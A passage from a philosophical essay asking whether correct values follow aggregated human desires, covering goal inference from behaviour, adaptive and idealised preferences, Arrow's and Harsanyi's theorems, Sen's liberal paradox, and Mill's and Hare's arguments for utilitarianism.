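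They assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. When they also gave the program the agent's true goals on 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, it obtained 89.5% of the maximum on average. When they gave it no goals but had it start by assuming the agent was close to rational, it obtained 86.4%. With neither the goals nor that assumption, the figure fell to 2.6%, because the program had almost no way to distinguish what the agents were pursuing from what they were avoiding, as one would expect from the theorem.

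Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a program to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples whose goals were already known. They proved that with enough data the method infers goals as well as the evidence allows, even from very inefficient behaviour, as long as the new behaviour is of the same kind as the examples. Experimenters can supply such examples when they set the task themselves. But nobody has a list of villagers whose true desires about grain are known, and compiling one would require the judgements that the method is meant to replace.

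Small errors in the assumptions can also matter a great deal. The standard methods assume that people discount future rewards at a steady rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if an observer gets this rate even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst-case result, and inference from choices often works well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the recommended routes by 16–24% on the researchers' own measure of quality. But researchers can fairly safely assume that most drivers want to reach their destination, and they have much less reason to assume that a villager who obeys a rule wants what the rule gives him.

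### Desires that the values produced

Suppose the investigator could somehow read people's desires directly. Some of those desires might still exist only because of the rule she was testing.

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person forms or changes it to suit what is available. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to criticise the utilitarian view that it is right to satisfy people's desires. Keeping the grapes from the fox no longer frustrates any desire, but he would have been better off with them. Elster also argued that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction could not help anyone decide what to do.

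The fox once wanted the grapes, so an observer could compare his desires before and after. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who have adapted to deprivation over many years. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, such people report higher well-being than their circumstances warrant. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a paper about young people who had rejected higher education, calls this self-abnegation and contrasts it with sour grapes. A woman who has never thought of owning land, for example, has no earlier desire for it that an observer could discover.

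A test that judges values by the desires they produced will favour those values. Suppose one village forbids women to own land and teaches girls that land is no concern of theirs, so only 10 of its 100 women want any. In the next village, which has no such rule, 90 of 100 women want land. An investigator who counts frustrated desires will rate the rule better in the first village, where it frustrates 10 women, than in the second, where it would frustrate 90. She would probably have got the same results if the villages had exchanged their daughters at birth.

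This also makes it hard to show that values follow desires, because in the first village the desires have followed the value. A survey taken on one day cannot show which came first, but history may help. If the village repealed its rule and women only later began to want land, the rule had probably been suppressing the desire. If women's discontent came before the repeal, their desires may have changed the rule.

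Ignoring every desire that people acquire from others or adjust to their circumstances would be excessive. Breakey, a critic of the standard objections, notes that few commentators would wholly dismiss adaptive preferences. Bruckner (*In defense of adaptive preferences*, 2009) argues that many of them are fully rational, and that a person's own appraisal of a preference distinguishes the good ones from the bad. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love conducting may be glad that her desires changed. This test works less well for the woman who does not want land, because her upbringing may also have taught her to approve of not wanting it.

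Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, holds that any defence of universal norms has to distinguish among people's actual desires. But someone who thinks satisfying desires makes a value correct cannot simply discard desires for bad things, because that would require another standard of what is bad.

A more modest approach is to set aside only the desires that depend on the rule under test. The villagers would want to eat no matter what they had been taught about property, so an investigator can ask how well the rule about grain serves that desire. This is much harder with a rule about honour or sexual purity, because most of the desires it satisfies may come from the same teaching as the rule.

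### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps the woman would want land if she knew what owning it was like. Many philosophers prefer to count idealised desires, which are what a person would want if fully informed and thinking clearly. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives the example of someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He would probably lose the desire if he knew. Richard Brandt proposed counting the desires that survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The "ideal conditions" in Lewis's definition of a value are similar, since he meant the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing.

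What an informed person wants may not benefit an uninformed one. James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he had trained his palate, but that he would gain nothing from being given it without that training. Peter Railton, who also used informed desires in his account of moral rightness, therefore imagined the informed person as an adviser to the uninformed one. On his account, what is good for Griffin is what a fully informed Griffin would want the actual Griffin to have, which might be a plainer food.

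Heathwood objects that the adviser might despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. A defender can stipulate that the adviser cares only about his counterpart's good. But then the account is circular, because it defines a person's good as whatever someone who wants his good would want for him.

David Enoch questioned why anyone should idealise, that is, give more weight to the desires people would have if they were better informed. People trust judgements of colour made in daylight because they think daylight reveals colours that are there anyway. Someone who thinks that desires detect an independent good can explain in the same way why informed desires are more reliable. But if things are good because people desire them, it is unclear why uninformed desires shouldn't make things good equally well. Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* again criticises philosophers who base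 normative facts on people's responses but privilege some responses over others.

The choice of conditions makes a practical difference. A man who vividly imagines his dinner passing through his gut may lose his appetite. Most people would call this a distortion, but they would call the other man's loss of appetite for the cherry pie an improvement. Both men have learned or imagined only true things, so treating them differently seems to require a view about which meal is worth wanting. The difficulty is greater for moral values. If a philosopher includes sympathy for others in the ideal conditions, people's idealised desires will favour rules that protect others, but only because of that choice.

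Idealisation has some support in ordinary practice. *On the limits of idealized values* mentions that people often ask what they would think if they understood a situation better. Some corrections also seem to respect a person's own desires. A man who picks a poisonous mushroom because he thinks it is edible does not want to eat poison, and we can say so without judging what is worth wanting. But this example only justifies correcting his mistakes about what he is getting. It gives no reason to count what he would want if he were calmer or more sympathetic. Correcting false beliefs also might not change what the woman in the village wants, since her upbringing may have shaped her tastes without giving her any.

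Lewis saw a related problem in his own theory, which he admitted came "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had had different dispositions. Idealised desires are also harder to identify than actual ones, because an investigator would have to infer what people want now, despite the theorem, and then predict how more information would change it.

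### Counting the desires people have

Heathwood defends counting actual desires. He distinguishes what is good for someone in itself from what is good for them all things considered. The man with the allergy longs for cherry pie, so getting it is good for him in itself. But the pie will make him ill, which will frustrate many of his other desires, such as his desires to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike. So eating it is bad for him overall, even if he would still crave it after learning about the allergy.

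The same reasoning covers some adaptive preferences. A woman who has no desire for land may still go hungry after her husband dies, and her hunger counts. But if she has learned to want very little, few of her desires will be frustrated. Heathwood concedes that his theory may be unable to explain why this seems unfortunate.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only genuine attraction toward well-being. In one of his examples, two friends both secretly long for the last slice of pizza. One insists that the other take it because that is the selfless thing to do, then craves it all evening but would not change his decision. Judged by his choice, he got what he wanted most. Heathwood thinks he gave up something good for himself, because he was attracted to the pizza and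 had only a sense of duty about giving it away.

Heathwood's theory is about what is good for an individual, but the distinction would also help an investigator separate what attracts people from what their values make them do. She could no longer rely on their choices, though, and would need evidence about how they feel. The distinction would not remove the influence of teaching either, because Heathwood counts moral desires, and even non-autonomous ones, if the person is genuinely attracted to their objects. Suppose two villages have the same rule against stealing, but children in the first learn to obey it grudgingly, while children in the second learn to love honesty. The rule protects the same grain and tools in both villages, but it satisfies more desires in the second.

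## Can many people's desires be added up into one standard?

Someone who knew exactly what each person in a town wanted would still need a rule for combining their desires. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on people's rankings of the options can meet a few modest conditions all at once.

### What rankings leave out

Suppose a town can afford one new amenity, and three residents rank the options like this:

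| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Night bus | Library | Pool |
| Tom | Library | Pool | Night bus |
| Ines | Pool | Night bus | Library |

Rosa and Ines prefer the bus to the library, Rosa and Tom prefer the library to the pool, and Tom and Ines prefer the pool to the bus. Whichever the town picks, two of the three would prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and they can arise just as easily when the options are moral rules.

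Arrow asked whether any other method would do better than majority voting. He required the following, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

- The method works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no one whose preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
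- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

When there are three or more options, no method meets all five conditions.

Some political theorists, following William Riker, conclude that the will of the people is an illusion. But a defender of aggregation can question the conditions, the first of which is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the town is choosing a tax rate, each resident may have a favourite rate and like other rates less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of such people always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. But moral codes differ in many ways at once, so people's preferences among them are unlikely to be this orderly.

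A more important restriction is that the method can use only rankings. The table would look the same even if Ines needed the pool to recover from an injury and Rosa and Tom hardly cared what the town built. Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences because, he wrote, adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense".

His last condition also excludes indirect evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another. If Rosa ranks eight other projects between the bus and the library, she probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other. Jean-Charles de Borda's voting method uses this information by giving options points for their positions, so it violates the condition. The method also rewards dishonesty, since a voter can hurt a rival option by falsely ranking it last. Borda is said to have answered that he intended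 his method for honest people.

Grades are another way to provide more information. If each resident grades every option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, the town can rank the options by their middle grade. This meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, and late in life Arrow accepted that his framework had left out this possibility. But the residents must mean roughly the same thing by "good". Michael Morreau showed that if their standards may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again. Amartya Sen proved something similar about numerical measures of preference. Even if the investigator knows how strongly each person prefers one option to another on that person's own scale, the impossibility still holds unless she can compare the scales.

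### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem on this problem. It uses numbers called utilities, which represent how strongly a person prefers an outcome, as shown by their choices between gambles.

If Rosa prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing, we can give the car a utility of 1 and receiving nothing a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the car and a 40% chance of nothing, the bicycle has a utility of 0.6. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Expected utility theory implies that Rosa prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility, as long as her preferences meet certain conditions. For example, they must not go in a circle, and mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two gambles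 must not change which one she prefers.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, made three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles obey expected utility theory.
2. The social preferences over gambles obey it too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

"Society" here just means the ranking that is supposed to take everyone into account. From these assumptions it follows that, for two people,

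social utility = (Rosa's weight × Rosa's utility) + (Tom's weight × Tom's utility),

plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The formula for a larger group has one such term for each person.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. In a version with bicycles, Rosa and Tom each care only about what they get themselves, and the social utility of neither getting anything is 0.

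1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them a bicycle and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives only Rosa a bicycle and tails gives only Tom one. Each has a one-half chance of a bicycle either way, so both are indifferent, and by the third assumption society is too.
2. By the second assumption, the social utility of a coin toss is the average of the social utilities of its two outcomes. The two averages must be equal. So the social utility of both getting bicycles equals that of only Rosa getting one plus that of only Tom getting one.
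3. Rosa is indifferent between a bicycle and a 60% chance of a car. If Tom gets nothing in either case, society must be indifferent as well. So giving only Rosa a bicycle has 0.6 times the social utility of giving only Rosa a car. The same reasoning applies to anything else she might get, so its social utility is always her utility multiplied by a fixed number, which is her weight.
4. Tom has a weight for the same reason. By step 2, the two contributions add up.

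The addition therefore comes from the arithmetic of probability. Nobody had to assume that a good society maximises a total.

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (Pivato), the third assumption guarantees only that some weights exist, and they may be zero or negative. A society could therefore count it as bad when Tom gets what he wants. To make every weight positive, we must also assume that society prefers one gamble to another whenever the first is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

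Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it concerns a single set of preferences. If Rosa came to prefer the library, some weights would again fit the social ranking, but the theorem doesn't require them to be the same weights. Anyone who says that values track desires would need to know how a standard ought to change as people's desires change, and the theorem can't show this on its own.

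### Whose scale counts for how much?

Suppose the town has dropped the pool and must choose between the bus and the library. Rosa and Tom have the utilities below, and the investigator gives both people equal weight.

| | Night bus | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 3 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |
| Total if Rosa's scale is doubled | 6 | 4 |

The library has the higher total on the first scale, and the bus has the higher total on the second. But Rosa would make the same choices on either scale, because doubling her utilities doubles the expected utility of every gamble and leaves the order of the gambles unchanged. The units of a utility scale are as arbitrary as the choice between miles and kilometres, so nothing she does could show whether the bus is worth 3 or 6 to her. This problem would remain even if the investigator could tell which of her choices were mistakes.

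One way to add up desires is to score each person's best option 1 and their worst 0. Suppose six neighbours would mildly like to share a bicycle that its owner badly needs for work. If the only options are to share it or not, sharing scores 6 and not sharing scores 1. This method treats people equally in one sense, but it gives a mild wish the same weight as a desperate need, which adding strengths of desire was supposed to avoid.

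People compare the strength of each other's desires fairly easily in everyday life. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He distinguishes comparisons of utility levels (is Rosa better off than Tom?) from comparisons of utility differences (would Rosa gain more from the bus than Tom would from the library?). Adding utilities requires only comparisons of differences, while John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off requires only comparisons of levels.

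Harsanyi thought that people's tastes differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience, and that psychological laws connect these causes to their utilities. Anyone who knew the laws could work out how much Tom would gain from the library. We know them only roughly, so we often make mistakes, especially about people whose backgrounds are very different from ours, but the possibility of error does not make a comparison meaningless. He admitted that some comparisons may be impossible to make. If a group claims to greatly enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art that he does not enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

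This is a good reply to someone who doubts that we can know anything about other minds, but a less convincing one to Arrow. Even if psychological laws predicted Tom's every choice and feeling, an investigator would still have to decide which of his feelings equals one unit on Rosa's scale. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the unit, an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, by this measure, a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income. Ng's unit also measures only happiness, and people want many things they will never experience, such as their grandchildren's prosperity after they die.

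In another argument, Harsanyi imagines a sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of being Rosa or Tom, with that person's tastes and circumstances. This observer also maximises a weighted sum, but the weights depend on whether he would rather be Rosa with a bus or Tom with a library. Two rational observers could disagree about that, and so about what the town should build.

### A sum of utilities or a sum of well-being?

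Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that even if somebody found a way to compare people's utility scales, Harsanyi would not have justified utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise total well-being. Economists choose utilities to predict preferences between gambles, and these numbers may not be proportional to how well someone's life is going.

Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome Rosa and Tom both have 5 units of well-being, and in another Rosa has 10 and Tom has none. Total well-being is the same in both, but total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal outcome higher. A person with this utility function would also prefer 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. The theorem therefore connects how much risk people should accept in their own lives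 with how much inequality society should accept between lives. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this connection makes the theorem significant even if Sen is right.

Harsanyi never really answered the objection. He accused Sen of a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", meaning that Sen would use the same sums but refuse to call them welfare.

Greaves gives a better defence of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She compares well-being to the size of a box. People can easily tell which of two cubes is bigger, but whether one is twice as big as the other has no definite answer until they decide whether to measure width, surface area or volume. She argues that "well-being", as the early utilitarians used the word, was indefinite in the same way. They could say which of two lives went better, but had not settled what would make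 one improvement exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was free to settle it by using gambles, and there was no other quantity that he had failed to measure. Greaves accepts that this supports only weighted utilitarianism, because people's scales may still be given different weights.

If utility is well-being, then an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have. The philosopher John Broome noted that this seems implausible at first. Greaves could reply that people who think so are probably imagining money or years of life, which are different quantities. But their reaction is still some evidence that people have a rough idea of amounts of well-being that does not come from gambles. There are also rival ways to measure well-being, such as asking how many years in one state of health are worth a year in another. If the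 defender chooses a measure because it makes the sum correct, she cannot then claim to have discovered that equality of well-being doesn't matter in itself.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, tried to answer Sen without redefining well-being. They imagine an observer who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the well-being numbers must then be utilities in Harsanyi's sense, and that anyone else who meets the conditions must maximise a weighted sum of them. But the square-root case does not satisfy their assumption, because an observer who added up well-being there would be indifferent to risks that the people themselves wanted to avoid. Sen could therefore reject the assumption for the same reason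 he rejected Harsanyi's interpretation. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examined two other replies, both from measurement theory. He found that one gives no compelling moral reason to use these numbers, and that the other relies on an extra assumption about the strength of preferences.

A similar problem arises for someone who wants to add up desires rather than measure well-being. If Tom prefers £40 for certain to an even chance of £100, he may want the first £40 much more than the next £60, or he may just dislike taking risks. Both explanations give the same utilities, so the utilities can't show which is true. Arrow and Rawls objected to using such numbers in ethics because they thought the numbers merely reflect attitudes to gambling.

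### Fair chances

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Rosa and Tom, who need it equally. It could give the kidney to Rosa or toss a coin. If either patient getting the kidney is equally good for society, then by Harsanyi's second assumption the coin toss is exactly as good as giving it to Rosa, because both possible results have the same social utility. Most people think the toss is better because it gives Tom a chance. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, concluded that social preferences need not obey expected utility theory.

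One reply is that Rosa getting the kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from Rosa getting it because a doctor favoured her. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that this is partly true, but notes that someone still has to explain how to redescribe the outcomes and whether this can be done without contradiction.

Someone who defends adding up desires can reply that if Tom would mind losing a fair draw less than being passed over, his utilities already count in favour of the toss. But fairness then matters only as much as the patients want it. A patient who has spent his life learning to give way to richer people might not mind being passed over, and the toss would then have no advantage. Many who share Diamond's intuition would say that this patient deserves a fair chance as much as anyone else.

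Harsanyi also supported a theorem that doesn't involve gambles, which Marcus Fleming first proved. It assumes that when two outcomes differ only for two people, which outcome is better doesn't depend on how everyone else is doing. With at least three people and some technical conditions, this also leads to a sum. The method takes a small gain for one person as the unit and counts how many equally valuable gains each other person receives. This avoids the dispute about risk, but somebody has to judge when a gain for Rosa is morally as valuable as a gain for Tom, and those judgments supply the weights used in the sum.

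### Agreement for conflicting reasons

People may want the same thing because they disagree about the facts, which is a possible reason to doubt the third assumption. Otherwise the assumption seems hard to reject, because if everyone is indifferent or prefers the same thing, there seems to be nobody on whose behalf society could object.

The owner of a bar wants the night bus because she is 90% sure that it will bring drinkers into the neighbourhood. The man next door wants it because he is 90% sure that it will take them home. Here are some invented utilities, on a scale that allows comparisons between the two:

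| | Bar owner | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus brings drinkers in | +10 | −12 | −2 |
| The bus takes drinkers home | −12 | +10 | −2 |

Each expects to gain (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 12) = 7.8, so they both vote for the bus. But the total falls by 2 whichever of them is right. They both support the bus only because they disagree about where the drinkers will go, and their agreement would end if they found out. Philosophers and economists call this spurious unanimity. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference.

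The obvious repair is to combine the residents' tastes with probabilities taken from the best evidence. This idealises their desires only modestly, like correcting the man who doesn't know he is allergic to cherries. It works well when there is evidence about the bus, but it is harder when nobody can put a definite probability on the result. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) is about people who each use a set of probabilities because they are too unsure to choose one. Even if they all use the same set, one version of the unanimity principle is incompatible with respecting everyone's tastes.

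*Spurious unanimity revisited* suggests that preferences may be enough after all, if we also consider preferences about options other than the two being compared. For example, the bar owner would vote against a rule sending drinkers home early, and her neighbour would vote for it. Someone who knew this could tell that they wanted different things from the bus. Using this evidence breaks Arrow's last condition, which gives defenders of aggregation another reason to drop it.

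### Meddlesome desires

So far every desire has counted for something. Sen's best-known objection concerns desires about other people's private lives. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) includes among its examples of private matters the colour of your own walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Sen thought society should leave such choices to you even if most people would prefer you to choose differently.

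He illustrated the problem with two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. In Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would rather see Prude forced to read it.

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book himself.

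1. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude's preference should prevail. So nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd's preference should prevail. So Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd. So Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

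Sen proved that no method of ranking options can work for every combination of preferences, follow unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over one private choice each. For some combinations of preferences, the rankings these conditions require form a cycle.

Arrow's problem becomes easier when the investigator can compare the strength of desires, but Sen's does not. Let the utilities be as follows:

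| | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Lewd | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 10 |

With equal weights, the best result is for Prude to read a book he doesn't want to read. Other weights could put "nobody reads" first, which would stop Lewd from reading a book he wants to read. If each man decided for himself, the result would be "Lewd reads". No positive weights can put that result first, since both men prefer "Prude reads".

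Perhaps they could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. A voluntary deal would respect their rights, but then the result would be acceptable because they had agreed to it. A higher total would not have justified imposing it on them. Both would also be tempted to cheat, because Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it.

Others have tried changing how the theorem describes freedom or preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds the same conflict in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom. Mapping Ignorance describes a result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who allowed people to understand the same events differently and found that individual rights could still conflict with unanimous preferences.

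A more direct solution is to ignore desires about other people's private lives. Then only Prude's desire not to read the book and Lewd's desire to read it count, so the conflict disappears. There is also a reason to do this apart from Sen's paradox. If a popular woman's friends all want her to get what she wants, counting their desires gives her more influence than a lonely woman who wants the same thing just as much.

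But it is hard to decide which desires to exclude. A villager who wants hungry strangers to be fed has a desire about other people's lives, and so does someone who wants nobody to steal from them. Ignoring all such desires would remove much of what people care about morally. Ignoring only the meddlesome ones requires a view about which matters are a person's own business, and we cannot get that view from the strength of Prude's desire. A defender of aggregation faces the same choice with sadistic desires, which belong to the question of why one person should care about what another wants.

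### What a defender can still claim

Aggregation is still useful, because in many cases the result is the same for any reasonable weights. Suppose that if the rule about grain were relaxed, the family that owns it would lose 20 units and each of 40 hungry households would gain 10. The total gain is 400, so the family's weight would have to be more than 20 times that of each hungry household to change the result. An investigator can reject such weights without a precise way of comparing desires, using only rough evidence of how much hunger matters to people and how much a surplus does.

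If a rule against stealing gives everyone more of what they want, as it may in the village of small farmers, it ranks above having no rule under any positive weights. But fairly small changes in the weights can reverse the choice between the bus and the library.

A defender can also point out that critics who refuse to add up utilities must reject at least one of Harsanyi's assumptions, as Diamond did. Anyone who accepts them all has to rank gambles as if adding up weighted utilities, whether or not they believe that such sums measure anything. But the second and third assumptions are about how society ought to rank gambles. Diamond could know everything about what Rosa and Tom want and still reject the second, so the defender needs a moral argument for it.

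## Does it follow from what each person desires that everyone ought to value the good of all?

Harsanyi's theorem is about how to combine people's desires, and it assumes that somebody wants to combine them. Tom may not want to, and he may wonder why Rosa's wishes for the town, which differ from his, should affect what he values. Anyone who thinks that the right values serve aggregate desires needs to give him a reason that doesn't assume that everyone's desires count. The philosophers John Stuart Mill and R. M. Hare looked for one, and so has Alonzo Fyfe, who developed a theory called desirism on his blog. All three start from what individuals want.

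### Mill's proof

Mill held that happiness is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) he defended this view in a notorious paragraph, which argues roughly as follows:

1. Each person desires his or her own happiness.
2. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
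3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
4. So the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.

Critics have accused Mill of equivocation in line 2, which means using one word in two senses. "Visible" means that people can see something, but Mill needs "desirable" to mean worth desiring, and people can desire many things that are not worth desiring. Mawson's *Mill's Proof* (2002) reports that G. E. Moore called the argument "naïve and artless" and marvelled that Mill could have offered it.

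Mill warned that claims about ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, and some of his defenders take this as permission to read his argument loosely. Millgram (2000), in *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, thinks the warning doesn't justify this, because Mill meant something specific by proof. For Mill, to prove that something is good is to show that it is a means to something people already admit to be good. Medicine, for example, is good because it restores health, and perhaps health is good because it makes people happier. Mill thought that such a chain could neither go on for ever nor run in a circle, so it had to stop at something with no further justification. It stops at desires, just as a chain of beliefs stops at sensations. Someone asked why she believes there is a bicycle outside can only answer that she sees it.

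On this reading, desire is evidence of what is desirable, as sight is evidence of what is there. Sayre-McCord (2009), among others, defends Mill this way in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*. Evidence can mislead, so the defence doesn't imply that everything people want is worth wanting. People can check what they see by touching or measuring it, but it is less clear how they could check a desire. The squash player who wants to smash his opponent's face doesn't regard his urge as even slight evidence that he should. Mill could reply that the urge conflicts with most of what the player wants, while the desire for happiness survives almost any amount of reflection. He also argued that if nobody had ever treated happiness as an end, nothing could convince people that it was one. This seems right, and it makes the first half of the proof reasonable, though modest, evidence that happiness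 is desirable.

But people also seem to want power, revenge and the prosperity of their grandchildren, and these desires may equally be evidence that things other than happiness are good. Mill answered that whatever people want for its own sake is part of their happiness. Millgram takes this to be true by definition for Mill, who treated "desiring something for its own sake" and "finding it pleasant" as two names for the same psychological fact. On this reading, Line 1 means only that people desire what they desire. The proof then comes very close to the view that correct values satisfy aggregate desires, but it also counts a vengeful man's revenge as part of the happiness that morality is supposed to promote.

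The step from line 3 to line 4 is harder to defend. Critics say it commits the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of each part is true of the whole. Millgram compares it to arguing that because a pay rise is good for each of Boeing's workers, it is good for Boeing. All persons taken together are not even an organisation that can do well or badly, as Boeing is.

Mill explained the step in a letter of 1868. He meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's and C's are too, then the sum of these goods must be a good, not that each person's happiness is a good to everyone else. But in line 3, Rosa's happiness is a good *to Rosa*, and Mill's explanation leaves out "to Rosa". If her happiness is simply a good, Tom has some reason to care about it. If it is only a good to Rosa, then adding Tom's happiness gives a list of things that are good to different people, and none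 of those people has a reason to promote everything on it.

Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought that an egoist could be answered if he claimed that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because from that point of view there is no reason to prefer his happiness to anyone else's. But Sidgwick thought this argument could not refute an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness.

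A defender of Mill can try to show that an egoist who thinks her own pain is bad must also think other people's pain is bad. When Rosa has a toothache, she thinks the pain is bad because of how it feels, and how it feels doesn't depend on whose pain it is. It would be strange for her to think that the same feeling in Tom's jaw was not bad at all. This argument is fairly convincing about pain but less so about Rosa's desire to win a race, since she wants *her* to win and need not see anything good in Tom's winning. Even if she grants that Tom's toothache is bad, she may still care more about her own children's toothaches. She would have to accept a further principle to be committed to giving everyone's pain equal weight.

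Mawson reconstructs Mill's proof so that it avoids this step. On his reading, Mill argues only that it is reasonable for each person to be a utilitarian, not that utilitarianism is true. The argument is that each person's ultimate end is his or her own happiness, and that people are most likely to achieve it if they aim at everyone's. Mawson adds that people will probably aim at the general happiness most wholeheartedly if they forget why they started, which he compares to kicking away a ladder after climbing it.

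This argument is valid, but it needs the doubtful factual premise that serving everyone's happiness always makes a person happier. People who share their neighbours' troubles are often happier for it. But the family that owns all the grain in the hungry village might have to give up a great deal to serve everyone else's happiness, and it is hard to believe that this would always make the family happier. If it didn't, Mawson's version would give the family no reason to share.

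### Hare's argument

Hare hoped to reach a similar conclusion from the logic of the word "ought". He set out the argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981):

1. To say sincerely that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it, which involves preferring that it be done.
2. Moral judgements are universal. If I say that I ought to do something to you, I must say the same about every situation exactly like this one, including an imaginary one in which I am in your position and have your preferences.
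3. If I fully understand what it would be like to be in your position, I acquire a preference about what should happen to me there, and it is as strong as yours.
4. So before I can make a moral judgement, I have to weigh your preferences as if they were my own.

In one of his examples, a driver wants to move a cyclist's bicycle so he can park. To add some numbers, suppose the driver's wish to park has a strength of 5, and the cyclist's wish that nobody move the bicycle has a strength of 2. When the driver imagines being the cyclist, he acquires a preference of strength 2 that the bicycle stay where it is if he is ever in her position. His judgement must cover both positions, and 5 outweighs 2, so he should conclude that he ought to move the bicycle. If the cyclist had a bad leg and needed to find the bicycle exactly where she left it, her preference might have a strength of 8, and the driver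 should leave it alone.

If more people are involved, the driver has to imagine being each of them in turn. He will reach the same verdict as someone who adds up everyone's preferences, although he has only consulted his own. The method does not solve the problem of comparing the strengths of different people's preferences, because it requires him to acquire a preference *as strong as* the cyclist's, which makes sense only if those strengths are already comparable.

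Most people would accept some version of the second premise. If the driver thinks he may move other people's bicycles but nobody in the same situation may move his, he is making an exception for himself, not a moral judgement. But a principle can be universal without weighing anyone's preferences. "Nobody may take what belongs to another, however much they need it" applies to everyone, and the woman at the station could still accept it when she imagined being the hungry child's father.

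In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie distinguished three things people mean by universalising a judgement. The first is to ignore the mere fact that I am I and you are you. The second is to imagine myself in your position while keeping my own tastes. The third is to take on your tastes and ideals as well. Mackie thought that the logic of moral language requires only the first. Hare needs the third sense, so his argument depends mostly on his third premise.

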